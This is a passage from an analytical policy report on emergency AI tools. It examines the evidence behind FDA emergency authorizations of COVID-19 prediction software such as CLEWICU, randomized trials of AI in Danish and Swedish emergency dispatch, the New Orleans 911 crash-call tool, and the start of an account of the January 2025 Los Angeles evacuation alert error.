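The COVID-19 pandemic is the best documented case of AI tools reaching hospitals with less evidence than usual. The FDA let companies supply a few of them under emergency use authorizations (EUAs), and the PREP Act probably shielded those companies from almost every lawsuit. Hospitals also used at least one tool that the FDA had not authorized. These tools were narrow prediction models from 2020 and 2021, far less capable than current AI. However, the records show fairly precisely what evidence the FDA accepted in a hurry and what later tests found.

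### The emergency test and the ordinary one

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* lets the FDA issue an emergency use authorization (EUA) only if it concludes that the disease is serious or life-threatening and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. Based on all the available evidence, it must also be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The FDA considers any controlled trials but can issue an EUA without them.

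In *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), FDA accepts that the "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than approval does. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) draw the same contrast with drug approval, which normally requires well-controlled trials.

The gap is smaller for medical devices, because the ordinary route is often less demanding than for drugs. According to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, a company must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness only for high-risk devices. A low- or moderate-risk device can get 510(k) clearance if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

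When the FDA grants an EUA, it must make sure, as far as the emergency allows, that doctors and patients are told what is still unknown about the product, that patients know they can refuse it, and that injuries it causes are reported. It may also require the company to collect data on how well the product works, and it may waive manufacturing quality rules. Use under an EUA does not legally count as a clinical investigation, so a hospital can use the product on thousands of patients without a research plan.

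### CLEWICU

CLEW Medical, an Israeli company, applied for ordinary clearance of its CLEWICU software on 18 March 2020, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. FDA granted the software an emergency use authorization (EUA) on 26 May, about ten weeks later. The software reads intensive care patients' vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and nursing notes, and alerts staff when a patient will probably need a breathing tube or drugs to support the circulation within eight hours.

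In its authorization letter, the FDA (2020) reasoned that intensive care units were full and that the software could help staff decide whom to treat first and spend less time close to infected patients. The evidence was a study of how people used the software and a retrospective validation, in which the company ran it on stored patient records. Nobody had treated a patient based on its alerts. The FDA waived the quality-system rules, which govern how a company designs and checks a device. It required the company and the hospitals to report injuries and malfunctions, made training compulsory, and banned advertising that suggested the product was safe or effective.

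According to FDA's *Emergency Use of the CLEWICU System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a fact sheet for hospital staff, the company developed the software on 2006–2017 records from two Massachusetts hospitals. It then validated the software on records from December 2019 to March 2020 from two hospitals in another health system. None of the patients in either set had COVID-19.

The results depended on how much information the software had about each patient. The instructions for use, CLEW Medical's *CLEWICU* (2020), report its sensitivity and its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were true.

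| Measure | Need for intubation | Need for circulation drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 80 data items | 53.7% | 56.9% |
| Positive predictive value, all 80 items | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| Sensitivity, 26 items | 25.9% | 27.4% |
| Positive predictive value, 26 items | 8.2% | 35.8% |

For intubation, the software missed nearly half of the cases and raised about 21 alerts for each true one. With 26 data items, which the company called a reasonable worst case, it missed about three quarters of them. A hospital in crisis would presumably be closer to that worst case than a calm hospital, because its nurses have less time to enter data.

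The intubation figures also rest on very few patients. The percentages and their confidence limits match a validation set with only 54 intubations, of which the software caught 29 with all the data and 14 with the reduced data. The true sensitivity with all the data could easily have been as low as 40%. CLEW Medical's instructions, which the FDA had authorized as part of the labelling, still described the system as having "high sensitivity with state-of-the-art precision".

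If each of the 29 correct predictions came from one alert, the software raised about 600 intubation alerts across seven intensive care units in up to four months, which is less than one per unit per day. A nurse could check that many, so the false alarms are a smaller problem than their rate suggests. More patients deteriorate in a ward full of COVID-19 cases, so a larger share of the alerts might have been correct there. The missed cases matter more, since staff who trust the software may pay less attention to a patient it has not flagged.

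The software also could not predict sudden events, such as a clot blocking blood flow in the lungs. This limitation mattered because COVID-19 often makes blood clot more easily.

The FDA's finding that there was no adequate alternative to CLEWICU was fairly narrow. The agency's fact sheet mentions other products that use early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. The FDA set these aside because they do not predict specific events such as intubation. CLEWICU therefore never had to show that it did better than a score hospitals already knew.

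A week after the authorization, the company told the FDA that its performance figures were wrong. On 30 June the FDA (2020) approved corrected tables, including those above, because of "corrections to validation testing". It did not say in its letter what the error was, what the old figures had been, or whether it had reweighed the benefits and risks. The waiver of the quality rules probably didn't cause the error, since the company must have done the validation before the FDA granted the waiver. But a longer review would have been more likely to catch it before any hospital relied on the figures.

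Unlike a SAFETY Act approval, the EUA did at least require the figures to be made public, so a hospital could read that the software had been developed and tested without data from any COVID-19 patients.

### What happened to the software afterwards

The FDA granted CLEWICU ordinary clearance on 9 January 2021, almost ten months after the company applied. That clearance covered a model that predicts unstable circulation and another that identifies low-risk patients. Neither it nor a second clearance in January 2024 covered the intubation model, and it is unclear whether the company ever sought clearance for that model. The intubation model therefore seems to have entered American hospitals only under the emergency rules. The FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* still lists the emergency authorization, which expires this month.

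The second clearance followed the ordinary route, and the company had to meet the same preset targets as for the first, according to the FDA (2024). The circulation model had to catch at least 60% of cases, and at least 10% of its alerts had to be true. In tests on more than 11,000 patient stays from two separate sources, it caught 63% and 69% of cases, and 12% and 10% of its alerts were true. Judged by the emergency figures, the circulation model would have narrowly missed the 60% target, and the intubation model would have missed both targets, though the FDA never set targets for intubation.

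These tests were retrospective too. Ordinary clearance did not require a trial in which doctors acted on the alerts, so patients did not lose such a trial because of the emergency. They did lose the fixed targets, the quality rules and the match between the test data and the patients. The federal rule for this type of device, which AGORA's *Adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator* reproduces, requires clinical data that represent the patients hospitals will use it on. If the tool was mainly for COVID-19 patients, data that included none of them would be hard to defend under that rule.

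The 2024 clearance also handles retraining better than the SAFETY Act does. The FDA approved a plan in advance that lets the company retrain the models without a new application if each new version meets the same minimum scores on data from at least three geographically diverse sites. No site may supply more than half of the data. A state that approved dispatch tools could copy this plan almost unchanged.

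### An armband, a rival and an unreviewed index

On 19 March 2021 the FDA authorized an armband made by Tiger Tech Solutions that uses light sensors and a machine-learning model to look for possible signs of COVID-19, such as a tendency to clot, in people without symptoms. In the FDA's figures, which cover 467 people without symptoms, the armband flagged 68 of the 69 who had the virus (98.6%) and correctly cleared 94.5% of the rest.

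Nearly 15% of the people in that study were infected, far more than one would expect in most of the schools, theme parks and stadiums the FDA had in mind. Suppose 10,000 people enter a stadium and 1% have the virus. At the study's rates, the armband would flag about 99 of the 100 infected people and about 545 of the others, so only about 15% of the people flagged would be infected. The armband might still be worthwhile if the only consequence of being flagged is a proper test, and the FDA stated that nobody should use it to diagnose or rule out infection.

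Dascena's COViage did much the same job as CLEWICU, but Dascena tested it on COVID-19 patients. The FDA (2020) authorized it on 24 September 2020 for adults in hospital with confirmed COVID-19. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients* reports that Dascena had tried it that spring on 197 such patients at five American hospitals, where it did better than an early warning score. MobiHealthNews' *CDS algorithm that predicts COVID-19 complications receives Emergency Use Authorization from FDA* gives its sensitivity for unstable circulation as 70.8%. The study was small and was the developer's own, but it suggests that a company could test a tool on COVID-19 patients within a few months, even during the first wave.

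Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, had a tool in use much sooner. Before the pandemic, it had developed the Deterioration Index, which scores how likely a hospital patient is to get worse. The index had no EUA, and dozens of hospitals were using it on COVID-19 patients in the spring of 2020, before anyone had published an independent test of it on such patients.

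Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the index on 392 COVID-19 admissions. In 103 of them the patient deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. Given one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, the index gave the higher score to the one who deteriorated 79% of the time. At a high cut-off, about three quarters of the patients it flagged deteriorated, but it flagged only 39% of all those who did. It was also fairly good at identifying a small group of patients likely to stay well. The unreviewed tool was therefore moderately useful for some decisions, but the hospitals that had already adopted it could not have known that.

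### Hundreds of models, few of them reliable

Academic researchers hurried as well. Laure Wynants and colleagues published a review of COVID-19 prediction models in *The BMJ* in April 2020 and kept updating it. The first version covered 31 models. By the fourth update, they had assessed 606 new models and retests of existing ones, nearly all for predicting how infected patients would fare. They rated 545 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. A high risk of bias means that the methods probably make a model look better than it is. Two thirds had too few patients, and performance was not measured properly for more than half.

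Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021), writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, of which 62 passed their screening for quality, and concluded that none of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use. Some researchers had merged public collections of images without noticing that the same pictures appeared in several of them, so they tested their models on images from the training set. Others compared scans of adults who had COVID-19 with scans of small children who had pneumonia, so a model trained on them may learn to tell children from adults instead of detecting COVID-19.

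Chee, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications for COVID-19 in Intensive Care and Emergency Settings*, reviewed the work closest to triage. Of the 764 studies they found, 14 met their criteria. Eleven of these developed prediction models, all at high risk of bias. None of the eleven reported whether predicted risks matched actual ones, so a patient given a 30% risk might have faced 10% or 60%. Only two handled missing data properly.

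Chee and colleagues' figures also suggest how much an easy test can overstate a model's accuracy. A model for detecting infection in emergency patients was right 60.5% of the time on separate data. Two similar models scored 82% and 86%, but their developers had tested them by repeatedly re-splitting the training data. Because the models differed, the testing method may not explain the whole gap. Wynants and colleagues saw the same pattern in the studies they trusted most, where models did clearly worse on new patients than in the studies that developed them. One exception, described by Chee and colleagues, was a Chinese model trained on 1,590 patients that performed well on three other groups, although they still rated the study at high risk of bias.

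Chee and colleagues would probably have faulted CLEWICU's validation. Under PROBAST, the checklist they used to judge bias, a validation study should include at least 100 cases of the outcome, and CLEWICU's figures for intubation are consistent with 54.

Most of the models in these reviews probably never influenced a patient's care, so the main harm was the wasted effort that London and Kimmelman had warned about.

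### How much of this to blame on immunity

Nobody has measured harm caused by emergency immunity itself, so the evidence does not support using CLEWICU, as opponents might, to show what happens when nobody can sue. The PREP Act applied nationwide, which left no state without it to compare. The FDA also lowered its evidence requirements for the same products, so the effects of immunity are very hard to separate from those of the lower requirements. Nobody has published a count of patients injured by any of these tools.

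Immunity is a poor explanation for the weak testing of the academic models and Epic's index. A researcher publishing a model in a journal has little reason to think about lawsuits, and Epic's index lacked the authorization that would most clearly have brought it under the PREP Act. Haste, scarce data and hospitals' eagerness for the tools were enough to produce weak testing without immunity. The nursing-home study is much better evidence of how immunity affects safety spending, though it did not involve software.

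Immunity may still have made it harder to learn from mistakes. If families had been able to sue over a missed alert, their lawyers could have asked CLEW Medical what was wrong with the first set of figures. No such suit is known, and the public record still doesn't contain the answer.

### When speed beats testing

The earlier model of a developer's incentives can be adapted to show when a tool is worth using before testing it. Let p now be the probability that the tool is good. Each use of a good tool gives an average benefit b, and each use of a bad one does an average harm h. An emergency offers N occasions to use the tool. Testing takes up the first n, during which nobody gets the tool, but it then shows with certainty whether the tool is good.

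Using the tool at once gives an expected value of

N·p·b − N·(1 − p)·h

Testing first means that people use only a good tool, and only on the occasions that are left:

(N − n)·p·b

Immediate use is better when the first expression is larger than the second. The term N·p·b cancels, which leaves n·p·b > N·(1 − p)·h, or

n/N > ((1 − p)/p)·(h/b)

The left side is the share of the emergency that testing takes up, and the right side is a threshold that rises with the chance that the tool is bad and the harm a bad tool would do.

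| Chance that the tool is good | Threshold if h = b | Threshold if h = 3b |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 67% | never |

If a tool has an 80% chance of being good (p = 0.8), and a bad tool does as much harm as a good one does good, using it untested is better when testing would take more than a quarter of the emergency. If a bad tool does three times as much harm as a good one does good, testing must take more than three quarters of the emergency. "Never" means that the tool would do more harm than good on average, so nobody should use it untested.

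CLEWICU received ordinary clearance seven and a half months after its EUA. If that wait is treated as the testing period, it used up about 21% of the time between the EUA and the end of the US public health emergency in May 2023. With p = 0.8 and equal stakes, waiting would have been slightly better than immediate use. But the same wait used up about 62% of the first year after the EUA, and over that period immediate use would have been much better. Nobody knew in May 2020 how long the pandemic would last, and the early months probably mattered more because intensive care units were full. The stakes also depend on how people use the tool, since software that adds alerts to normal monitoring can do less damage than software that replaces it.

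The same formula gives different answers for the director during the flood and the county that employed her. Once the water was rising, any proper test would have outlasted the emergency, so n equalled N, and she was right to switch the tool on if she had reason to think it would do more good than harm on average. In the months before, a test would have used up no flood calls, so n was zero and testing first was better unless the tool was certain to work.

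Tests are imperfect, and the more bad tools a test lets through, the weaker the case for waiting for its results. A longer validation of CLEWICU on patients without COVID-19, for example, might have delayed the software without showing whether it worked during the pandemic.

### Using a tool and measuring it together

Hospitals and call centres can also start using a tool on some people immediately and compare them with others. Suppose a tool could be used 1,000 times and has an 80% chance of working (p = 0.8), and each use gains one unit if it works and loses one if it doesn't (b = h = 1). Using it immediately gives an expected net benefit of 1,000 × 0.6 = 600. Testing it first, for a period covering 250 of those uses, gives 750 × 0.8 = 600, the same. If a hospital instead uses the tool for a random half of the 250 patients during the test, that half adds 125 × 0.6 = 75. The hospital then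 keeps the tool only if it works, which gives 600 as before, so the total is 675.

Immediate use is sometimes better. At p = 0.9, it gives 800 and the half-and-half approach gives 775, because withholding a tool that is very likely good does more harm than the information can offset. But 90% confidence is hard to justify for a tool that nobody has tried on the patients concerned.

From March 2020, doctors in Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned COVID-19 patients to one of several treatments or to usual care. By June the trial had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives and that hydroxychloroquine did not. The U.S. FDA had authorized hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in March, and it revoked the authorization in June.

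The FDA encourages controlled trials alongside an emergency use authorization, and it could have required the collection of performance data as a condition of CLEWICU's, but its authorization letter did not. The agency relied on reports of injuries and malfunctions, which work better for a pump that breaks than for software that is expected to make some errors even when it works as designed. When CLEWICU gave no warning and a patient then needed a breathing tube, the nurse saw an ordinary deterioration and had nothing unusual to report. Only a count of all intubations, with and without a warning, would have shown how well the software worked on COVID-19.

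A dispatch centre could get that count without risk to any caller by running the tool during smaller storms with its rankings hidden from staff, then comparing the rankings with what crews found on arrival.

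## Whether AI improves emergency dispatch and triage

The case for using immunity or lighter testing to get emergency AI tools into use faster depends on whether the tools help. For dispatch, the evidence is limited and comes almost entirely from ordinary days rather than disasters. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) identified 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomized trials, one in Denmark and one in Sweden. The best-known American tool, in New Orleans, appears to have had no controlled test.

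### New Orleans

In August 2026 several American news outlets reported that New Orleans was replacing its 911 call-takers with AI. They had picked up a Shreveport Times story, *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (Tyler, 2026), which described a new tool that the city was still testing and that was now answering emergency calls.

The tool handles only repeat reports of car crashes, so it is not a general replacement for staff. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, says in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) that the tool went live in the autumn of 2023, though its director, Karl Fasold, first said it had been in use for two years. The newspaper's parent company rewrote the headline on 10 August and the paper apologised a day later, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for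 incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

Fasold said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash in the city brings in 20 or more calls, and that someone reporting a heart attack has to wait behind them. Carbyne, which makes software for emergency call centres, developed the tool with OPCD to shorten that queue. It answers only if every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported to 911. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except yes, in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the tool tells them that 911 knows about the crash and that they may hang up unless they were involved or have something to add. OPCD told Fox News that the tool can't end a call, send responders or judge urgency, and that it isn't a large language model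 like ChatGPT.

The published figures on errors and delays come from the agency and the vendor. OPCD told Fox News that its staff reviewed every call the tool handled in the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports more than 3,500 events in 90 days, with distressed callers answered up to 40 seconds sooner on average. Fasold estimates that the tool saves call-takers at least two hours a day.

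If the agency checked about 3,500 calls and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,200, or about one call a month at that volume. A review of recordings may also miss a caller who says yes while looking at a different crash around the corner and then hangs up. Fasold told Audacy that staff don't need to call such people back, because their calls no longer count as abandoned. The 40-second figure has no control group, so changes in staffing could explain part of it.

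The tool has been used in one real disaster. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a pickup truck into the New Year's crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. An AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and for about 20 seconds the centre recorded the attack as a hit-and-run crash, according to GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Somebody, perhaps a police officer, had presumably already logged a crash there, since the tool works only near a reported one. The two calls reached a person because of a rule that uncertain calls go to staff. But a witness who had only confirmed that a vehicle had hit people could have hung up without mentioning that the driver did it on purpose.

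The tool seems to work because it makes no judgment about who needs help most. Fasold told Axios that an AI mistake on other 911 calls could kill someone, and that the agency would never take that chance (*No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, 2026). OPCD is trying out other kinds of call clusters only in a test environment.

Copying the 200-metre rule for floods would be risky because twenty calls from one flooded street may come from twenty houses with people trapped in them, whereas twenty calls about one crash are mostly duplicates. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a US government fact sheet, nevertheless suggests something similar for a large building collapse. Callers inside the zone with the most calls, including anyone trapped under the rubble, would hear a recording with safety and evacuation instructions, while those outside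 it would reach a person.

### A better detector that did not help

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated every second how likely it was that someone's heart had stopped. Between September 2018 and December 2019, whenever the estimate passed a threshold, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an on-screen alert or not. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics working under ordinary conditions.

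The main comparison covers the 654 flagged calls that turned out to be real arrests and met the trial's other criteria.

| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model caught 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%.

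The alerts helped so little partly because the model mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers also noticed. Dispatchers without the alert recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, and it could easily have missed a gain of two or three.

The bigger reason is probably that 82% of the alerts the dispatchers saw were false, and people learn to discount an alarm that is usually wrong. Dispatchers who saw alerts still missed 22 arrests that the model had flagged. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that they also had no way to tell a good alert from a bad one, because the tool gave no reasons for its predictions. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have trained the dispatchers more.

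Better training might also have sent out many more ambulances, though. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, shown or hidden, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have been manageable on an ordinary day, since it would have raised the total by only 2.7%. During a flood, when other people are waiting for those ambulances, a dispatcher who ignores the alert may well be right.

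A tool's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that adopting it will help a county's patients. A developer could truthfully advertise that its model recognises cardiac arrest better than dispatchers do, yet the county's patients might be no better off. If immunity led more centres to adopt such a tool, some people would lose their right to sue in exchange for very little benefit.

### Ranking patients when ambulances run short

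The Swedish trial is closer to the flood because it concerned a shortage of ambulances. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran at two dispatch centres from February 2021 to December 2024. It covered cases where two or more low-priority patients were waiting when an ambulance became free. In a random half of those cases, the screen marked the patient a model rated as highest risk. The dispatcher then chose a patient after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

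The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, as measured by a standard early warning score. Ties also counted as correct. Across 1,245 such shortages, dispatchers with the tool chose correctly 68.3% of the time and those without it 62.5%. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the tool roughly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance. Dispatchers with the tool also sent the ambulance faster, in a median of 96 seconds instead of 202.

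The result is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues say that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is statistically significant. They stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 cases, partly so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers may also have repeated the randomization when they were assigned to work without the tool. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. The trial measured whether the sicker patient got the first ambulance, and didn't show that the tool improved survival.

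The difference in tasks may explain why this tool seemed to influence dispatchers when the Danish one did not. The Danish dispatchers were already forming a view of a single call when the alert interrupted them, and the alert was usually wrong. The Swedish dispatchers had to compare patients whom other people had spoken to, which is hard, and without the tool they did only slightly better than chance. A false alarm was also impossible, because the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. The flood involves the same kind of choice, with boats instead of ambulances.

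But the trial left out most of what would matter in a flood. It covered only adults whom a nurse had already judged to be low priority. Dispatchers were told to exclude cases where geography or a patient's surroundings affected the choice, for example because someone was outdoors and at risk of hypothermia, so the study would not have included a woman in a house with rising water.

The trial shows that dispatch centres don't need a large staff to test AI. The two centres serve about 499,000 people between them, and each has two or three nurses and one ambulance dispatcher on duty. They ran a randomized trial with open-source software. It took almost four years, so a county would have to start testing long before a disaster.

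### Trusting the tool too much

The Swedish dispatchers showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, while the Danish dispatchers showed the opposite problem. The Swedish dispatchers' screens displayed a red mark when the model's confidence was high and an orange one when it was low. They followed the model's choice 81.7% of the time when its confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low, even though that choice was correct in 78.5% of the high-confidence cases and only 67.4% of the others.

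This was less careless than it looks, because even when the model was unsure, it did a little better than dispatchers did without it. Spangler and colleagues estimate that if staff had always followed the tool, they would have been right 72.2% of the time instead of 68.3%. When dispatchers overruled the model, they made the result worse more often than not.

There is some evidence that a call-taker who follows a tested tool on an ordinary day is acting reasonably, and a court should hesitate to blame her for failing to overrule it. The same evidence weakens the case for relying on a human as the main safeguard. People who have learned over months that overruling the tool usually makes decisions worse, and who ignore signs that its output is uncertain, are unlikely to overrule it on the rare occasion when it is badly wrong. A developer that defends itself by arguing that a person made the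 final decision is relying on a check that may not work.

Explaining a model's predictions may not solve this. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) warns that a plausible explanation can make a clinician more confident without making the prediction more correct. It also cites research across 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found model outputs harder to interpret. Disasters tend to put less experienced clinicians on shift, as hospitals call in volunteers and staff from other wards.

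### Other dispatch tools and chatbots

Eleven of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed developed a model and tested it on past records from the same source. None of the eleven tested its model on data from elsewhere or checked whether the predicted risks matched the actual ones. Lee and colleagues rated all eleven at high risk of bias.

Even so, the results are mixed. One model was about as accurate as dispatchers (75.0% against 76.8%). Another assigned the right level of urgency in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists, because it ranked far fewer cases too high (31.1% against 45.7%). But it also under-triaged more cases, ranking 8.1% as less urgent than they were, against 6.7% for the specialists.

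In 1,000 calls, that model would spare about 146 people an unnecessarily urgent response and rank about 14 more people too low. This could be worthwhile in a shortage, because the freed ambulances can go to others. But liability would arise mainly from the 14, whose families could point to a specific ranking that a person might not have made, while nobody would know whom the freed ambulances saved. This imbalance is the best argument in the dispatch evidence for softening liability. Developers should also have to publish a model's under-triage rate, since overall accuracy would have hidden the 14 errors.

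*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian model that combines the words of a call with the patient's medical history. On past calls it caught 81.0% of strokes and correctly cleared 79.6% of the other patients. It also flagged 9 of 14 strokes that dispatchers had missed, a tiny sample. But strokes made up 23% of the calls in the data, and the real share is nearer 1%, since the region had roughly 650 stroke patients a year and the dispatch centre takes about 56,000 calls. At a 1% rate, the model would catch 81 of the 100 strokes in 10,000 calls and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Dispatchers would probably learn to ignore it even faster than in Copenhagen. Iversen and colleagues haven't yet tuned the threshold, and present the work as a first exploration.

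The tests of chatbots used written scenarios or simulated calls. In one that Lee and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics on which ambulance request should come first 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. In another, several cooperating chatbots played out emergency calls, and physicians who reviewed the system found its advice appropriate in 91% of them.

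Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o Mini and would very likely do better on the same scenarios, but it is less clear how well those results would predict performance on real calls. A scenario gives the model the relevant facts in order, whereas a real caller may be shouting, wrong about the address or unable to say whether her husband is breathing. An agreement rate also doesn't measure under-triage. A chatbot that disagrees with paramedics in a quarter of cases could be sending help to a patient whose need is slightly less urgent, or it could be leaving someone to die.

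American call centres already use AI on live calls, mostly routine ones. NTIA's fact sheet quotes the 911 director of Monterey County, California, whose system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker, for $1,000 a month or less. These figures measure workload. The county would need to follow up a sample of the 2,920 calls to learn whether any of the callers needed an ambulance.

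### Hospitals and mass casualties

Saleem and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency departments up to February 2025. Of the 20 that evaluated a tool in some practical way, eight tested it live or on patients as they arrived. Seven used only old records, and most of the others asked staff for their opinions of the tool.

Some models performed well in live use. One, tried at 12 hospitals in the same system, ranked a random pair of patients correctly 87% of the time on later records and 85% in real time, although its risk estimates needed adjusting. Other models seem decent by their ranking scores but catch few of the patients they are meant to find. One, tested on records from two Australian emergency departments, had a ranking score of 0.717 but flagged only 10.8% of those patients at the chosen cut-off.

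Saleem and colleagues also found that whether staff adopted a tool depended more on how well it fitted their records system and routines, and on whether clinicians had been involved, than on its accuracy. Hospitals can't arrange these things on the night of a disaster, so one that switches on a new triage tool in a crisis would lack the conditions under which such tools have worked.

The Triage Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, is the test that most resembles a disaster. Teams use robots and sensors to find and assess casualties at staged mass-casualty scenes. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the challenge and $1.5 million with drones and Spot, a four-legged robot. The competition compares teams with one another, but a rescue service would want to know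 how the robots compare with medics on the same site, especially how many badly injured people each ranks too low. Even robots that do worse than medics could be worth having if they can enter a collapsed building or a chemical spill where medics can't go.

### From an ordinary day to a flood

Good results on past calls seem to carry over to new calls on ordinary days. The Danish model caught 84.1% of cardiac arrests in an earlier study of old recordings and 85.0% on live calls. The Swedish researchers monitored their model for nearly four years and found no steady decline in performance, although they retrained it once early on after a suspected drop.

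A model that works in ordinary emergencies may not work as well in a disaster, because the words in dispatchers' notes change suddenly. The Swedish model was trained on notes that dispatchers typed during calls, and it used only words and word pairs that had appeared more than 500 times. Words describing people on roofs or water at the windowsill would rarely appear that often in an ordinary year. The model would ignore them and rank the caller on the remaining information, such as age and time of day.

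A disaster also changes the mix of calls. Suppose a flood triples the number of calls in Copenhagen without causing any more cardiac arrests. Even if the model works exactly as before, the share of its alerts that are real falls from about 18% to about 7%, because three times as many calls can trigger false alarms. Dispatchers already ignored many alerts at the higher rate, and they would now be right to ignore more.

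The Danish servers were too small and failed to process a quarter of the calls during the 16-month trial, even in normal conditions. The Swedish tool needed a completed form and a valid Swedish identity number for every patient, but in a surge staff skip fields, and visitors have no number. Its dispatchers also had time to talk to the nurses before deciding, which they may not have during a disaster. A 2023 study of the Danish model's errors after it went into use, summarised by Lee and colleagues, linked missed cardiac arrests to language barriers and misleading descriptions of symptoms. Both are likely to be more common when people call from a disaster on someone else's behalf.

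Staff also perform worse in disasters, which gives supporters of quick deployment a real argument. A tool that loses accuracy in a flood might still beat staff who have been answering calls for 14 hours. In the Swedish trial, the model on its own would have been right 72.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for random choice. If nobody has time to compare callers, taking them in the order they rang is not much better than choosing at random. The model could lose three quarters of its advantage over random choice and still be slightly better than taking callers in order. Nobody has measured whether any dispatch model keeps that much of its advantage in a disaster.

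A model can also do worse than random if a detail that usually indicates safety indicates danger in a flood. On most days, a caller who reports water in her house has a burst pipe. A tool that had learned this from thousands of calls would, with high confidence, give low priority to a woman drowning in a flood and to everyone else calling from her street.

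## Whether AI improves evacuation warnings and damage mapping

A wrong ranking in a dispatch centre usually harms one caller. An evacuation warning covers everyone in an area, and a damage map can steer rescuers away from a whole neighbourhood, so one error can affect thousands of people. Lawsuits over false and missing warnings can also differ greatly. A false warning causes small losses for many people, while a missing one may lead to a few deaths, and the families then struggle to prove that a warning would have saved their relatives.

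### From forecast to phone

Modern evacuations use several kinds of software. Forecasting models estimate where a fire or flood will spread, and traffic models estimate how long an area would take to empty. Mapping software divides a county into zones in advance, so that a fire commander can name the zone to evacuate. Alerting software converts the zone into a polygon on a map and sends it to a federal gateway with a short message for phones inside the polygon.

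AI can be used at any of these points. Lim (2026) notes in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* that researchers have used machine learning extensively for forecasting, but that few have checked whether better forecasts lead people to protect themselves.

Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress in a letter that field commanders decide which zones to evacuate, and that emergency office staff write and send the message with software from Genasys. Staff used to draw each area by hand, which the county describes as slow and prone to errors. CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles says it has added new safeguards* reports that a Genasys algorithm now draws the areas, using population density, hazards and available evacuation routes.

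The new process was faster but still slow for a fire in high winds. According to the Associated Press (2025), sending an alert took 20 to 30 minutes during the January 2025 fires, compared with 30 to 60 under the old system.

### The Los Angeles alert of 9 January 2025

On 9 January 2025, two days after the Palisades and Eaton fires broke out, Los Angeles County staff prepared an evacuation warning for people near the new Kenneth Fire. At 3:56 p.m. the warning went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents.

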